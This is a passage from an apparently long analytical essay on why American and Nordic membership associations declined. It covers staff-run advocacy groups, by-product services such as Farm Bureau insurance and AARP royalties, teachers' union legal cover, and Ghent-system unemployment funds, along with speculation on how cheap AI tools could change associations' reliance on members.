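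The foundation played the same role for a latent group that, in Olson's terms, the largest member plays in a privileged group. It cared enough about the result to pay most of the cost, so nobody had to solve the free-rider problem among the people who would benefit. But those people then had no dues to withhold if they disliked what the advocacy group did in their name.

The old federations had also drawn in people who weren't looking for politics. A man might join for the companionship or the sick pay and learn about a pension campaign later, whereas a letter asking for money works best on someone who already has an opinion. The federations gave members practice in running things, too. Skocpol estimates that between 3 and 5 percent of American adults held a leadership post in one of the 20 largest federations of 1955.

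### Did groups without members push out the others?

Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers*, tested whether staff-only groups had displaced membership groups. They tracked 4,832 organizations listed in the public affairs section of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a national directory. Both kinds multiplied between 1968 and 1998, but membership groups consistently made up 59 to 69 percent of the total. The share of staff-only groups was highest in 1968, before most of the growth.

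Walker and colleagues then looked at how the number of staff-only groups affected the founding of membership groups, and vice versa. In the peace and human rights fields, more staff-only groups in one year were followed by more new membership groups in the next. They found signs of displacement only among women's groups, where the evidence was weak and confined to the years before 1978. They explain the pattern by a division of labour. The Industrial Areas Foundation, for instance, has no members of its own, but its staff help people set up and maintain community organizations in poor neighbourhoods. The share of membership groups with any chapters also rose, from about 21 percent in 1974 to more than 40 percent in 1998.

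This is good evidence against the idea that staff-only groups took over public affairs, but weaker evidence about what members did. The study counts organizations, so a federation of a million people has the same weight as a list of a thousand. The chapter measure records only whether a group had chapters, so the Audubon Society's result did not change between 1958 and the 1990s, although its average chapter grew about thirteenfold. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether membership became thinner.

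Staff-run groups could still win. Skocpol cites the political scientist Jeffrey Berry's finding that citizen groups increasingly beat business in direct legislative fights. They tended to win on causes that appealed to middle-class supporters, such as the environment, while groups speaking for blue-collar workers lost ground. She compares the GI Bill with President Clinton's health insurance plan, which failed in 1994, when no broad federation campaigned for reform across the country. The comparison is suggestive, but two bills fifty years apart differ in too many ways for it to prove much.

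### Which causes hold up?

Direct mail and patrons explain the form of the new groups well. Gardner and Edelman both built their organizations on money that did not depend on local chapters. In the directory data, the median staff-only group had a budget of about $319,000, against $100,000 for the median group of individual members. But cheap mail doesn't explain why Masons stopped going to their lodges, and it didn't force groups to give up chapters. The National Rifle Association and the National Right to Life Committee used modern methods of mass recruitment in the same decades and kept strong local units. Gordon Silverstein's Washington Monthly review of Skocpol's book adds that the Christian right, frustrated in the 1980s by the limits of its influence, went back to building a federation.

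The change in elite careers has the best statistical support. Lawyers and managers once rose through the ranks of a lodge or a veterans' post alongside their neighbours. Later they could take a senior staff job in an advocacy group or donate to one. Skocpol, Cobb and Klofstad (2005), in *Disconnection and Reorganization*, coded the affiliations that Massachusetts state senators listed in official directories, at five-year intervals from 1900 to 2000. Before 1970, at least 70 percent of the senators who named any group named two or more that mixed social classes. By the 1990s fewer than half did. The share of senators with ties to two or more bodies without members, such as the boards of charities, rose from at most 5 percent before 1960 to at least 40 percent after 1980.

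Among senators who entered office after 1965, cross-class and popular groups made up a share of listed affiliations 26 percentage points smaller than among earlier entrants, after allowing for age, party, sex and occupation. Being born thirty years later accounted for a smaller difference, about 9 points. Senators also dropped the American Legion, the VFW and the Elks faster than other men in the state did. This fits Skocpol's view that the elite left first. But the evidence covers only 40 politicians at a time in one state, and politicians list the ties they want voters to see. It can't show that ordinary members left because the senators had.

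The argument that women's paid work weakened the old associations rests mainly on timing. Educated married women, many of them former teachers, had run much of the old civic life, and after the 1960s most such women had jobs. Yet Skocpol notes that women who work part-time are more likely than housewives to join groups or volunteer. Employment may have done less to reduce women's willingness to take part than to hurt associations whose members had to meet at the same time and place.

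Exclusion by race and sex was another weakness. In a 1997 survey by the sociologist Robert Wuthnow, 90 percent of Americans said they would be very unlikely to join a group with a history of racial discrimination, and 58 percent said the same of groups limited to one sex. People overstate their principles to interviewers, but the Massachusetts senators' behavior was consistent with these answers. They kept listing Irish Catholic and African American associations while dropping most other fraternal ones. The Vietnam War, unpopular among educated young men, also weakened the patriotic appeal of veterans' groups and lodges.

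Putnam instead attributed about half the decline to the replacement of an unusually public-spirited generation by its children, and perhaps a quarter to television. These were rough estimates, and he fitted no formal model. The senators' birth dates give his account some support. The federations would probably have shrunk even without computers, and cheap mail mostly shaped what replaced them.

### Cheaper communication and Olson's conditions

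The internet then cut the cost of reaching people much further. In *Which Public Goods Are Endangered?* (2003), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Gisela Sin argued that Olson's theory relied on assumptions about communication that were reasonable in 1965 but no longer held. In their model, people can tell many others a great deal at little cost. Large groups then lose some of their handicap, because organization costs need not rise so steeply with size and members can more easily notice who contributes. But under some conditions, the new technology makes a collective good harder to provide.

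The levy example above suggests one way this could happen. The tools that help an association find members also help its members find a rival that sells the same insurance without the levy.

MoveOn began in 1998 with an online petition that asked Congress to censure President Clinton over the Lewinsky affair and move on. People who signed left an email address, and the organizers treated them as members from then on. Karpf (2009) reported that ten years later MoveOn had a list of more than 4.5 million people and had spent over $90 million in an election year. It had fewer than 50 staff, or about one for every 90,000 names on the list.

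David Karpf, a scholar of political campaigning, saw this as a change in what it means to be a member. In an interview with The Journalist's Resource, he said that members once came to meetings and took turns as secretary. From about the 1970s they wrote an annual cheque, and now they need only be on a list. When he asks an audience who is on MoveOn's list, some people raise their hands, but most of them lower their hands when he asks who is a member.

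MoveOn's staff send trial emails on different issues to samples of its email list, see which ones get a response and build campaigns on those. Karpf calls this passive democratic feedback, and it limits the staff, since a campaign that nobody supports will fail. In 2008 MoveOn also organized some 900,000 volunteers, so it still needed people's time as well as their money. But the staff write the options, and someone who ignores an email can't propose a different campaign in the way a delegate at a Grand Lodge could.

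### Why cheap tools didn't bring chapters back

Karpf (2012) argued in *The MoveOn Effect* that the internet had led to "organizing through different organizations", while a popular view held that people could now organize without any. He expected some of these organizations to be federations. His main hope was Democracy for America, which grew out of Howard Dean's failed presidential campaign and inherited a list of 3.5 million supporters and chapters in many towns. Volunteers in its Philadelphia affiliate used online tools to avoid much of the tedious work that Karpf knew from the Sierra Club. Democracy for America later scrapped its chapters, copied MoveOn's structure, and closed in December 2022.

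Looking back in 2023, Karpf thought he should have compared chapters with list-based groups, not with earlier chapters. Digital tools had made chapters easier to organize, but list-based groups had become easier still. A list needs one petition that catches on, while a federation needs enough people in dozens of places at once, which usually takes a rare event such as a presidential campaign that invites local action. The federation must then give those people a reason to keep meeting, train volunteers and settle their quarrels.

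The Sierra Club's experience shows that letting members govern is expensive. In 2002 the organizer and scholar Marshall Ganz told the Club's board that an association without an annual convention was only pretending to be a grassroots one. The Club held its first convention in 2005. Six thousand people came, 700 delegates debated strategy, and the leaders learned that members were ready to make climate change the top priority, which Karpf thinks would otherwise have taken them several more years. He wanted a convention every two or four years until he learned how much the first had cost. Members used to give $25 or $30 a year by post, and the Club could spend that money on anything, including a convention. Donors who respond to an email usually pay for one thing, such as a newspaper advertisement, and few will respond to an appeal to fund a dispute procedure.

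Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) gives the best evidence on what chapters gain from the demanding work of developing activists. Han, a political scientist, studied local chapters of two national associations, one for health and one for the environment, and compared chapters that had strong records of getting people involved with chapters that had weak ones. She used observation, interviews, surveys and field experiments. In some chapters, a few "lone wolves" did the research and wrote the submissions themselves. Mobilizers tried to get as many people as possible to take an easy step, such as signing a petition. Organizers gave people responsibility, coached them and built relationships among them. The most active chapters combined mobilizing with organizing, while the weak ones relied on lone wolves.

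Because Han chose chapters by their results, some may have trained leaders because they already had keen members. The field experiments partly address this problem, though they tested single techniques and not a whole way of running a chapter. If she is right, AI tools pose a problem because they make mobilizing easier but help the lone wolf most, since one volunteer can now analyse a county budget in an evening without asking anyone to share the work.

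### Protests that gather too easily

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar argument about protest in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months on buses, sound equipment and bargaining between rival groups, and drew on organizations that had taken years to build. In 2013, protesters using social media filled Istanbul's Gezi Park within days. Tufekci argued that the slow work had taught the earlier movement to make decisions together and to change tactics. A movement that skips this work can draw a huge crowd but have no accepted way to decide what to do next, which she called a tactical freeze. Governments can also judge from a march's size what its organizers could do later, and size is a weaker sign when the march took less effort to organize.

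Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argued in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012) that people who share a cause in their own words, through their own contacts, don't need a formal organization to recruit or coordinate them. One of their cases was the Spanish *indignados*, who occupied city squares in 2011. Some people from those protests later helped to build the party Podemos, so a quick protest may come before an organization instead of replacing it. Karpf takes a middle position, holding that a movement's energy dissipates unless somebody deliberately captures it, and that every successful hashtag movement has eventually become one or more organizations.

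That last claim is hard to test, because a movement that leaves no organization behind is less likely to be remembered as a success. Tufekci's argument is also hard to test, since many of the protests she studied faced police violence and governments that would have resisted any movement. Her argument is most convincing on the narrower point that a large crowd is no longer good evidence that its members can act together afterwards.

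### When leaders can do without members

In all these cases, leaders recruit members and put up with their demands partly because they need the members' dues and labour. When a cheaper source of money or labour appears, leaders have less reason to do so, even if their intentions stay the same.

AI could further reduce the number of members an association needs. Suppose an association keeps $10 of each member's dues after the cost of serving her, and employs a policy analyst for $100,000 a year. It needs 10,000 members to cover that salary. If AI does the same work for $5,000, the association needs only 500 members, and a single donor could replace even those by giving that amount. But 500 tenants who could never have hired an analyst could also afford the AI's work if they organized.

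The parallel with direct mail is strong because AI now cheaply handles the research, drafting and fundraising letters that the new professionals handled in the 1970s. The postal groups still depended on thousands of donors, who could stop giving. AI could remove that check by letting an advocacy group run on little money.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. Much of the federations' decline came from racial exclusion, the Vietnam War and changes in women's work, none of which AI repeats. Also, it was the head office that used foundation grants and computerized mailing lists, whereas members can use AI themselves. A branch treasurer could examine the national accounts, and a few delegates could draft a serious alternative to the leadership's plan. This might make it easier for members to govern an association, though the quarrels and training that Karpf found expensive would still take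 people's time.

Some kinds of influence also require people. A union can't strike without its workers, and a legislator cares whether voters in her own district will turn out. If AI makes letters and petitions almost effortless to produce, officials will probably give them less weight and listen more to people who come in person. That would make members more valuable to any organization that can get them to show up.

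An association could also write its dependence on members into its rules. The Odd Fellows' Grand Lodge depended on a tax for each lodge member, so its officers lost income whenever a lodge shrank. A modern association could tie its central budget to the number of members who vote at branch meetings, and cap what it accepts from any one donor. Its leaders would still need members for revenue even after software had taken over most of the work.

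## Private services that pay for lobbying: the Farm Bureau, AARP and British teachers' unions

An association that sells its members a useful service still needs them as customers, even if grants and software have replaced them as donors and volunteers. That makes by-product financing, in which services help pay for lobbying or bargaining, attractive to anyone who wants to organize an AI-augmented population. The American Farm Bureau Federation has used it to lobby for farmers, AARP to lobby for Americans aged 50 and over, and British teachers' unions to bargain over pay.

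### How the Farm Bureau got its members

Farmers were the largest group in the early United States, yet they had no lasting lobby before the Civil War, and most of the organizations they founded afterwards collapsed within a few years. In Olson's account, the Farm Bureau survived because the government gave it services to offer its members. Under the Smith-Lever Act of 1914, the federal government helped states pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would fund an agent only in a county where farmers had formed an association, which came to be called a Farm Bureau. These associations soon combined into state bodies and, in 1919, into the national Federation. Members received technical publications and priority for the agent's help, while other farmers were usually helped last or not at all.

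The Federation had 466,000 members in 1921 and only 163,000 in 1933. Over the same years it helped create a powerful bloc of farm-state legislators and pass laws that farmers liked, so political success wasn't enough to keep members. Olson blamed the loss on a change in the agents' role. Rival organizations had objected that taxpayers were subsidizing a lobby, and an agreement then barred agents from recruiting for the Farm Bureau or collecting its dues. Non-members found it easier to get an agent's help, so they had less reason to join. But farm prices were also low for much of this period, and many farmers must have stopped paying dues to save money.

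Comparing Illinois with neighbouring Iowa is more convincing, because farmers in the two states faced much the same prices. In 1925 the Illinois Farm Bureau had a tenth fewer members than Iowa's, but by 1933 it had twice as many. Its lawyer, Donald Kirkpatrick, had designed a new kind of cooperative. Customers normally own a cooperative, but in Illinois the lobbying organization held all the voting stock. Its casualty insurer sold policies only to people who were or would become members. Its farm-supply and marketing cooperatives traded with anyone but generally paid their yearly refunds only to members. For many farmers the refund was worth far more than the dues.

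Other states copied the design, and national membership passed 1.2 million in 1947 and stayed above 1.5 million from 1953. Olson, who interviewed hundreds of Farm Bureau and Farmers Union members and leaders, noted that the Farm Bureau seemed to grow fastest when polls and elections suggested its policies were least popular. The Farm Bureau's research director thought parts of Olson's account were mistaken or misleading.

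### Illinois lets its insurance customers go

People who don't farm also buy the insurance. Even in Olson's day, the Illinois insurer had 337,000 policies in force, more than the number of farmers in the state. By 2024 the Illinois Farm Bureau had about 400,000 members, according to the article *Illinois Farm Bureau expelled from national organization*. Western Livestock Journal's *Illinois Farm Bureau ousted by AFBF* put the number of farmers among them at 70,000, or about one in six. Each member paid roughly $20 a year, of which $5 went to the national Federation.

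Most of these members were outside the latent group, so they were paying, through by-product financing, for a lobby that served other people. Olson's theory explains why farmers won't pay for their own lobby, but a town driver who cancels her membership isn't free riding on farm subsidies, because she gets no share of them and helps fund them as a taxpayer.

In 2024 the insurer, Country Financial, decided to drop the membership requirement for personal and commercial policies from January 2025 but keep it for farm policies. Country Financial and the Illinois Farm Bureau have the same board of directors, so the association's own leaders made this choice. According to AgriNews (2024), the state president, Brian Duncan, said the insurer had to modernize to stay competitive, and that a membership rule limited to Illinois had become a problem as sales moved online. A statement from the Illinois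 side, which Public Now republished, also mentioned complaints from customers and sales staff.

The national Federation voted in November 2024 to expel Illinois. Like the Odd Fellows' Grand Lodge, which taxed each lodge by the member, the Federation had a financial interest in the head count. At $5 each, Illinois's 400,000 members brought in $2 million a year, while its 70,000 farmers alone would bring in $350,000. The difference of $1.65 million is about four-fifths of the $2.1 million the Federation spent on lobbying in 2022, though it also collects dues from other states. Illinois sued, citing a 1990 settlement in which the Federation had promised not to end the state's membership because of its affiliates' business activities (WGLT 2024). That December the Federation agreed to wait for the litigation to finish, a county Farm Bureau manager told WMOI (*IFB Membership Expulsion Delayed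 Amid Litigation with AFBF*).

### Can a rival always undercut the association?

The Illinois decision looks like a small version of the levy example, with commercial insurers as the cheaper rivals. Economists usually trace the claim that such rivals must win to Stigler's *Free Riders and Collective Action* (1974). Stigler thought that many firms could manage without a by-product. Firms in an industry differ in size and interests, so some gain enough from a joint venture to pay towards it, and he preferred the term "cheap riders". His argument applies poorly to a million people who each stand to gain $50.

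*Can by-product lobbying firms compete?* (Pecorino 2001) responds to the criticism with a model of monopolistic competition, in which many sellers offer similar but not identical products. An association in such a market can charge slightly more than its rivals and lose only some of its customers. Whether it has enough money left over for lobbying depends on what makes its product different.

The Illinois case only partly supports Stigler's argument. The evidence that competition forced the change comes from the managers who made it, and $20 is a small addition to most insurance bills. Having to join a farm organization halfway through an online purchase may have deterred buyers more than the money did. The membership requirement had also survived competition from ordinary insurers for generations. It ended where buyers could most easily compare policies but continued for farm policies, whose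 buyers already had some interest in the Farm Bureau.

The Farm Bureau's businesses also had some protection. Cooperatives enjoyed favourable tax treatment, and the insurers may have profited from rural drivers' lower accident rates. An organization can also defend itself through bundling if it controls both the lobby and something its members can't do without. Olson contrasted the American Medical Association, which publishes its own journals, with the association of American professors, which had much less political power and whose members' journals come from separate learned societies.

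### AARP and the value of a name

AARP grew out of an association of retired teachers whose founder, Ethel Percy Andrus, had looked for an insurer willing to cover them. It doesn't insure anyone itself. Insurers and other companies pay it royalties to use its name, and it earns more from these than from members' dues. The best-known product sold under the name is a range of Medigap policies, which pay costs that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, leaves to the patient. UnitedHealthcare sells them, and buyers must join AARP.

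Federal rules standardize Medigap policies in most states, so policies with the same plan letter must cover the same things whichever insurer sells them. AARP's Medigap royalty therefore has to come from something other than better cover. Part of it may reflect group purchasing, since an insurer that can reach millions of members through one organization spends less on finding customers. Older buyers may also trust AARP's name when they can't judge an insurer for themselves, and some may never compare prices.

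AI would affect these sources of income differently. An assistant that lists every local insurer's price for the same plan would quickly help buyers who never compared prices, and AARP's partner would have to match the lowest price or lose them. The saving from group purchasing would survive, because it lowers the insurer's costs. The effect on trust is uncertain, because some people will trust an assistant's recommendation as they once trusted AARP's, while others may want a familiar organization to vouch for a policy because so much of the advice they see comes from machines.

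### Why British teachers join unions

British teachers have an unusually good reason to free ride. Unions negotiate or lobby over pay and conditions nationally, so the outcome applies to every teacher in a state school, and since 1990 employers have not been allowed to refuse to hire non-members. Yet union density among teachers rose from 76.5 percent in 1993 to 87 percent in 2005, while it fell by 6 percentage points in the rest of the workforce.

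The economist Murphy argued in *Why Unions Survive* (a 2019 working paper, published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2020) that many teachers join a union for legal insurance. If a pupil accuses a teacher of misconduct, the union sends a representative to the school's internal hearings and provides a lawyer if the case goes further. It does this only for teachers who were members both when the incident allegedly happened and when the accusation came, so they have to join before any trouble starts. In Murphy's survey of 176 teachers, who could choose more than one main reason for joining, 85 percent chose support against allegations and 56 percent chose better terms and conditions.

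To test the idea, Murphy needed something that made teachers more afraid of allegations without otherwise changing their view of unions, so he used newspaper stories. He collected 1,709 articles about teachers from national newspapers and graded them by how much they would worry an innocent person. A case that a court threw out counted as extremely relevant, and a teacher's confession to a serious offence counted as irrelevant. He matched the stories to survey answers from 30,392 teachers in 20 regions between 1993 and 2010, then tested whether more of a region's teachers belonged to a union in the year after it produced more accusation stories than usual. He controlled for national changes from year to year and for each teacher's age, sex, qualifications and type of school.

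Five more stories in a region raised the chance that a teacher there was a member by 2.2 percentage points the following year, and the effect disappeared after about 18 months. Stories of little relevance to an innocent teacher had no effect. Secondary teachers responded to stories about other secondary teachers but not primary teachers, and men responded to stories about men but not women. Women were a partial exception to the pattern because they also responded more to stories about men. Murphy suggests that they may think false accusations are more common in those cases.

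Murphy found no sign that membership was already higher before the stories appeared, as it should have been if strong regional unions were getting more stories into the papers. The stories also had no significant effect on union membership among other public-sector graduates, so a general swing towards unions is an unlikely explanation. The estimate for classroom assistants was larger than the one for teachers but too imprecise to rely on. With only 20 regions, the usual margins of error can mislead, though a second method of calculating them gave similar results.

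Murphy's estimate that the stories explain 45 percent of the growth in teachers' union membership between 1992 and 2010 deserves less confidence. It relies on national story counts, which required him to replace his separate allowance for each year with a straight-line trend. The estimate may therefore include the effects of anything else that rose and fell over the same years. Some of the national stories also came from the unions themselves, which were in effect advertising the danger they insured against. Among the stories that mentioned no region, 82 percent reported unions warning about false allegations.

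The danger was real, however. Murphy obtained records from 118 English local authorities, which showed about 1.5 allegations a year for every 100 teachers. Officials did not uphold 46 percent of them. At those rates, a teacher has a 0.69 percent chance each year of facing an allegation that is not upheld, and about a one in four chance over a 35-year career if the risk is spread evenly.

A commercial insurer could in principle act as Stigler's rival and sell the same protection without the cost of a union. Murphy telephoned the five largest insurers in Britain every year from 2011 to 2016 and found none that did. He suggests two reasons. A policy that covered only allegations would attract the teachers most likely to face one, whereas unions also attract people who join for other reasons. And a teacher may bring a union representative to an internal hearing, but not an adviser of her own.

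### When advice costs almost nothing

A general AI assistant is a new kind of rival, because people who already use one for other things can ask it about a contract, a pension or a disciplinary letter at no extra cost. Murphy's model helps to show what this might do to a union. Suppose a teacher cares only about legal cover. She joins if

*p* × *g* > *c*

where *p* is her yearly chance of an allegation, *g* is what the union's help would then be worth to her, and *c* is the annual dues. The two largest unions charged about £170 in 2015. If she counts only allegations that fail, at 0.69 percent a year, the help must be worth about £24,600 to justify the dues. That isn't much if her career is at stake. A teacher who would lose £500,000 in future earnings should join if the union raises her chance of being cleared by five percentage points.

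Suppose an AI assistant helps non-members prepare their defence so well that the union's advantage shrinks to two points. The union's help is then worth £10,000 to a teacher when she needs it, and £69 a year before she knows whether she will, so she would be paying about £100 a year for other things. She may be willing to, because she is anxious about risk, wants the union to win better pay or likes her colleagues. But the union can no longer count on legal cover to keep her as a member.

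*g* depends mostly on the parts of the service that an assistant can't supply. An assistant can explain the procedure and draft a statement, but it can't accompany a teacher to a hearing that admits only union representatives, pay a barrister or pressure the head teacher afterwards. The unions therefore benefit a good deal from the rule on hearings, and a government could weaken them by letting teachers bring any adviser they like. Assistants could also raise *p*, since an angry parent can now produce a formal complaint in minutes.

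The Farm Bureau's early history is the closest precedent for how free advice from AI assistants could affect associations. County agents gave members expert help that others struggled to get, and membership fell by 65 percent as that help became easier to get without joining. The Bureau recovered by selling services that involved money and a long-term obligation, such as paying insurance claims and refunds. By this reasoning, AI assistants most threaten associations that mainly sell information, such as newsletters, career guides or answers to routine legal questions, and are less of a threat to those that represent people, pay claims or control access to a job.

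A test for any such loss would compare associations that sell mostly advice with associations in the same occupations that sell representation, before and after their members began to use assistants. If the first group lost members faster, AI would be a plausible cause. Falling membership or fewer website visits would not be enough evidence, because many associations were losing members long before assistants appeared. The Illinois change is not an example, since the insurer blamed online sales and competing companies and did not mention AI. Murphy's data end in 2010, too early to show an effect.

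### Who controls the politics?

Members who join for a service have little control over the lobby it pays for. Olson pointed out that they have a reason to stay even when they disagree with the lobby's policies, which may help explain why so many lobbies take positions their members dislike. In Illinois, members had even less control because the lobbying organization held the votes that customers of a cooperative or mutual insurer would normally have. The organization wrote approvingly in a pamphlet that this kept the insurance companies "forever under the direction of the parent organization".

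AARP's members have occasionally protested, as in 2003, when tens of thousands resigned after it endorsed the law that added prescription drugs to Medicare. They were far less than 1 percent of its about 35 million members. Most of the others may have agreed with the endorsement, not noticed it, or not wanted to give up their discounts and insurance. No one, including AARP's leaders, can tell which from membership or renewal figures alone.

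British teachers are better placed, because several unions recruit in the same schools and the two largest charged almost the same dues. A teacher who dislikes one union's politics can join another and keep her legal cover. If she switched to a commercial insurer instead, she would no longer be supporting any union's lobbying. An association that funds its lobbying through member services could give members some of the same freedom to choose by letting them direct their levy, for example to a campaign they prefer, while they keep the service.

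Illinois, by contrast, has separated the two purchases. Its roughly 330,000 non-farming members can now keep their car insurance and stop paying the $20. If a tenth of them choose to keep paying, and Illinois stays in the national Federation, the Federation will receive about $165,000 a year from them instead of $1.65 million, leaving its lobbyists much less to spend.

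## Nordic unions, unemployment insurance and cheaper rivals

In the early 1990s, Finnish workers became able to stop paying for a union and keep the unemployment insurance that most people bought together with membership, a choice like the one Illinois drivers got in 2025. Danish workers got a similar choice in 2002. In both countries a rival copied the unions' main selective incentive and left out most of their collective work, so these are probably the closest historical tests of what a cheap AI-run service could do to an association. In Sweden, by comparison, the government raised the price of the insurance and the rival stayed small.

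### How unions came to sell unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance is voluntary in all three countries. A worker who joins an unemployment fund and pays its fee receives a benefit if she loses her job after working long enough to qualify. Someone who never joined may have to live on social assistance, which is lower. Unions run most of the funds, but the state pays most of the cost. *New trajectories of unionization in the Nordic Ghent countries* (Høgedahl and Kongshøj, 2017) reports that until the 1990s members' contributions covered only about 5 percent of spending in Finland and Sweden and about 20 percent in Denmark. Researchers call this arrangement the Ghent system, after the Belgian city.

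Unions ran the funds for their own trades, so most workers joined both a fund and a union, although the law did not require fund members to join a union. In surveys, many union members said that access to the fund was an important reason for joining. In Olson's terms, the state was paying for most of the unions' selective incentive, much as American governments had done for the Farm Bureau.

Union-run unemployment insurance, known as the Ghent system, was a powerful incentive to join a union. Høgedahl and Kongshøj cite an estimate that between 1980 and 2010 union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, fell by 27 percentage points less in Ghent countries than elsewhere. Norway replaced its union funds with a compulsory system in 1938, and its density was about 55 percent for most of the 2000s and 2010s. Sweden's reached about 85 percent in the 1980s and again in the 1990s,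 according to the sociologist Anders Kjellberg's *Den svenska modellen 2026* (2026).

### Finland: a fund with no union attached

The Finnish fund YTK dates from 1991. According to Kansan Uutiset's *Loimaan kassa*, a regional association of business owners was behind it, and its first director was a former textile and leather manufacturer who argued that employees should be free to choose how they insured themselves. Employees in any trade, anywhere in the country, could join. Høgedahl and Kongshøj note that the right-wing government then in office did not help create the fund, though it may have made official approval easier.

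YTK had 17,000 members in 1992, 158,000 in 2000, 308,000 in 2010 and 491,000 in 2020. Growth has since almost stopped. The fund had 531,000 members at the end of 2025 and slightly fewer in September 2026, still more than a fifth of Finnish employees. Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund undermining unions* puts union density at 85 percent in 1993, and Kjellberg's latest figure is 51 percent, the same as Norway's. The two sources may count differently, but union funds no longer seem to give Finland any advantage in density.

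Böckerman and Uusitalo (2006), in *Erosion of the Ghent System and Union Membership Decline*, used data on individual workers to explain the first part of the fall, when union membership dropped more than 10 points in less than ten years. Changes in the labour market and the make-up of the workforce accounted for only about a quarter of the drop. They concluded that the independent fund was the main reason for the rest. Høgedahl and Kongshøj attribute to the fund about 75 percent of an 11-point fall between 1993 and 2002, or roughly 8 points.

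A rough calculation suggests that 8 points is possible but high. Eurofound reports that 6 percent of women and 8 percent of men in the labour force belonged to YTK in 2000. By 2002 the fund had grown by more than a quarter, so its share must have been about 9 percent. If 85 percent of those people would otherwise have joined a union, as 85 percent of employees had in 1993, the unions lost nearly 8 points to the fund. But YTK's members were mostly young people in private services in the south of the country, who would probably have been harder for unions to recruit than the average worker.

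An earlier version of the study, *Union Membership and the Erosion of the Ghent System*, traced the fall in membership to people born after the early 1960s, who were less inclined to join unions than older people were. A rival that wins people over when they first choose a fund would produce this pattern, but so would a generational change like the one Putnam blamed for the decline of American lodges.

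The following decade provides clearer evidence that people were switching funds. Between 2004 and 2014, the share of the workforce in any unemployment fund fell only slightly, from 75 to 73 percent, while the share in union-linked funds fell from 66 to 60 percent. Finns still wanted the insurance, but more of them were buying it from YTK.

### What YTK charges and what it leaves out

YTK charges more than some other Finnish funds. *Unemployment funds*, a list published by the funds' federation, TYJ, gives its fee as €102 a year, against €84 for the service workers' fund, €90 for the Pro fund and €54 for the lawyers' and doctors' fund. These fees are a poor guide to how efficiently each fund operates, because they also depend on how many members lose their jobs. YTK says that unemployment among its members affects its fee most, and it assumes a rate of about 7.5 percent. Lawyers and doctors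 presumably lose their jobs less often. Members' fees also cover only a small part of the benefits. YTK's 531,000 members pay about €54 million a year in total, while all the Finnish funds together paid out €1.8 billion in earnings-related benefits in 2025, according to *Unemployment funds 2025* (2026) by the financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

A worker who moves to YTK therefore saves the union dues but not the cost of the insurance. This resembles the earlier levy example, except that taxpayers and employers pay most of the supply cost for both sides. Workers could already join a union-linked fund without joining the union, but YTK had the advantage of making the cheaper choice obvious, because it had no union to decline. It is also simple to pay for, with one payment a year and no deductions from wages.

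In 2006 YTK also began to sell individual help, including legal aid. Its add-on, YTK Worklife, costs €31 in 2026, which brings the total to €133 (YTK's own figures). The add-on includes help with disputes at work, legal and liability insurance, online courses and discounts. Kjellberg puts the number of Worklife members at about 250,000, so their Worklife fees can't bring in much more than €8 million a year.

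That €31 is a useful price for an individual service without bargaining, but it doesn't measure what the same service costs a union, whose help may go further. A union representative in the building can raise a complaint with the manager the same afternoon, and dues pay for her training and for the agreement she relies on.

### Denmark: unions that rarely bargain

Denmark's government also wanted an independent fund, run by the state, but couldn't get a majority in parliament. A 2002 compromise instead let every existing fund recruit in any trade. This opened the market to what Danes call alternative or "yellow" unions, which have their own funds, take members from all occupations and charge much less than the traditional unions. They sell insurance and individual help. Kjellberg notes that they generally don't negotiate collective agreements, have no workplace representatives and keep no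 strike funds.

Tax policy widened the price gap. In 2010 the government capped the tax deduction for union dues at 3,000 kroner a year, about €400. Høgedahl and Kongshøj write that the government chose this cap so that members of traditional unions would lose part of their deduction while members of the cheaper unions kept all of theirs. Surveys found that this price advantage was the main reason members switched. A later government raised the cap from 2015.

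Overall union density fell from 74 percent in 2000 to 67 percent in 2024, but density without the alternative unions fell from 72 to 53 percent, according to figures that Kjellberg (2026) presented in Oslo in January. The alternative unions grew from about 2 percent of employees to 14 percent, which accounts for at most 12 of the 19 points that the traditional unions lost. The true share is probably smaller, because some members of these cheaper unions would otherwise have joined no union.

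Changes in the kinds of jobs people do explain part of the rest. Danmarks Statistik's *Fortsat stigning i antal fagforeningsmedlemmer* (2026) shows that the largest confederation, FH, lost 302,600 members between 2007 and 2025, while the graduates' confederation gained 180,800. This is consistent with Denmark having more engineers and fewer labourers. Ibsen and Arnholtz (2026), in *Organisationsgrad på det danske arbejdsmarked*, give the same explanation for 3F, the main union for unskilled workers, which has lost more than 146,000 members since 2008, but they doubt that the decline in unskilled jobs explains the whole loss.

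Meanwhile Det Faglige Hus, an alternative union, grew from 55,000 members to 207,000 and passed 3F in 2025. Ibsen and Arnholtz add that it consists of three organizations, the largest called Bedst og Billigst ("Best and Cheapest"), and that none of the three is bigger than 3F. By their count, 51.9 percent of Danish employees now belong to a union in one of the main confederations. Nearly 470,000 people belong to unions outside them, most of which are alternative unions.

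### Sweden: a higher price and a small rival

Sweden has had an independent fund, Alfa-kassan, since 1998. Shin and Böckerman (2019) recall that many researchers expected such funds to steadily draw members away from the unions, but at the end of 2025 Alfa-kassan had about 173,000 members, or 4 percent of all fund members. The damage to Swedish unions came from a new centre-right coalition government, which on 1 January 2007 raised the fees that members paid to all funds and tied them to unemployment within each fund. Høgedahl and Kongshøj put the average rise at about a third, and at up to 59 percent where unemployment was high. The same reform abolished the tax deductions for fund fees and union dues.

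Over the next two years the unions lost 245,000 members and their funds lost about 400,000. Union density fell from 77 to 71 percent. The speed of the fall leaves little doubt that the reform caused it, but the reform raised the price of the insurance and of union membership on the same day, so nobody can tell how many people left because they saw the two as one package. Alfa-kassan couldn't gain much from this because its fees rose too. Most of those who left the union funds went without the insurance.

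The government scrapped the higher fees in 2014, but not all the members came back. Density has stayed between 68 and 70 percent since 2011, and was 69 percent in 2025. Manual and white-collar workers both had a density of 77 percent in 2006, but by 2025 it had fallen to 59 percent among manual workers and 74 percent among white-collar workers. In the private sector, white-collar density fell from 69 to 63 percent by 2008 and has since risen to 70 percent, its highest level in the period.

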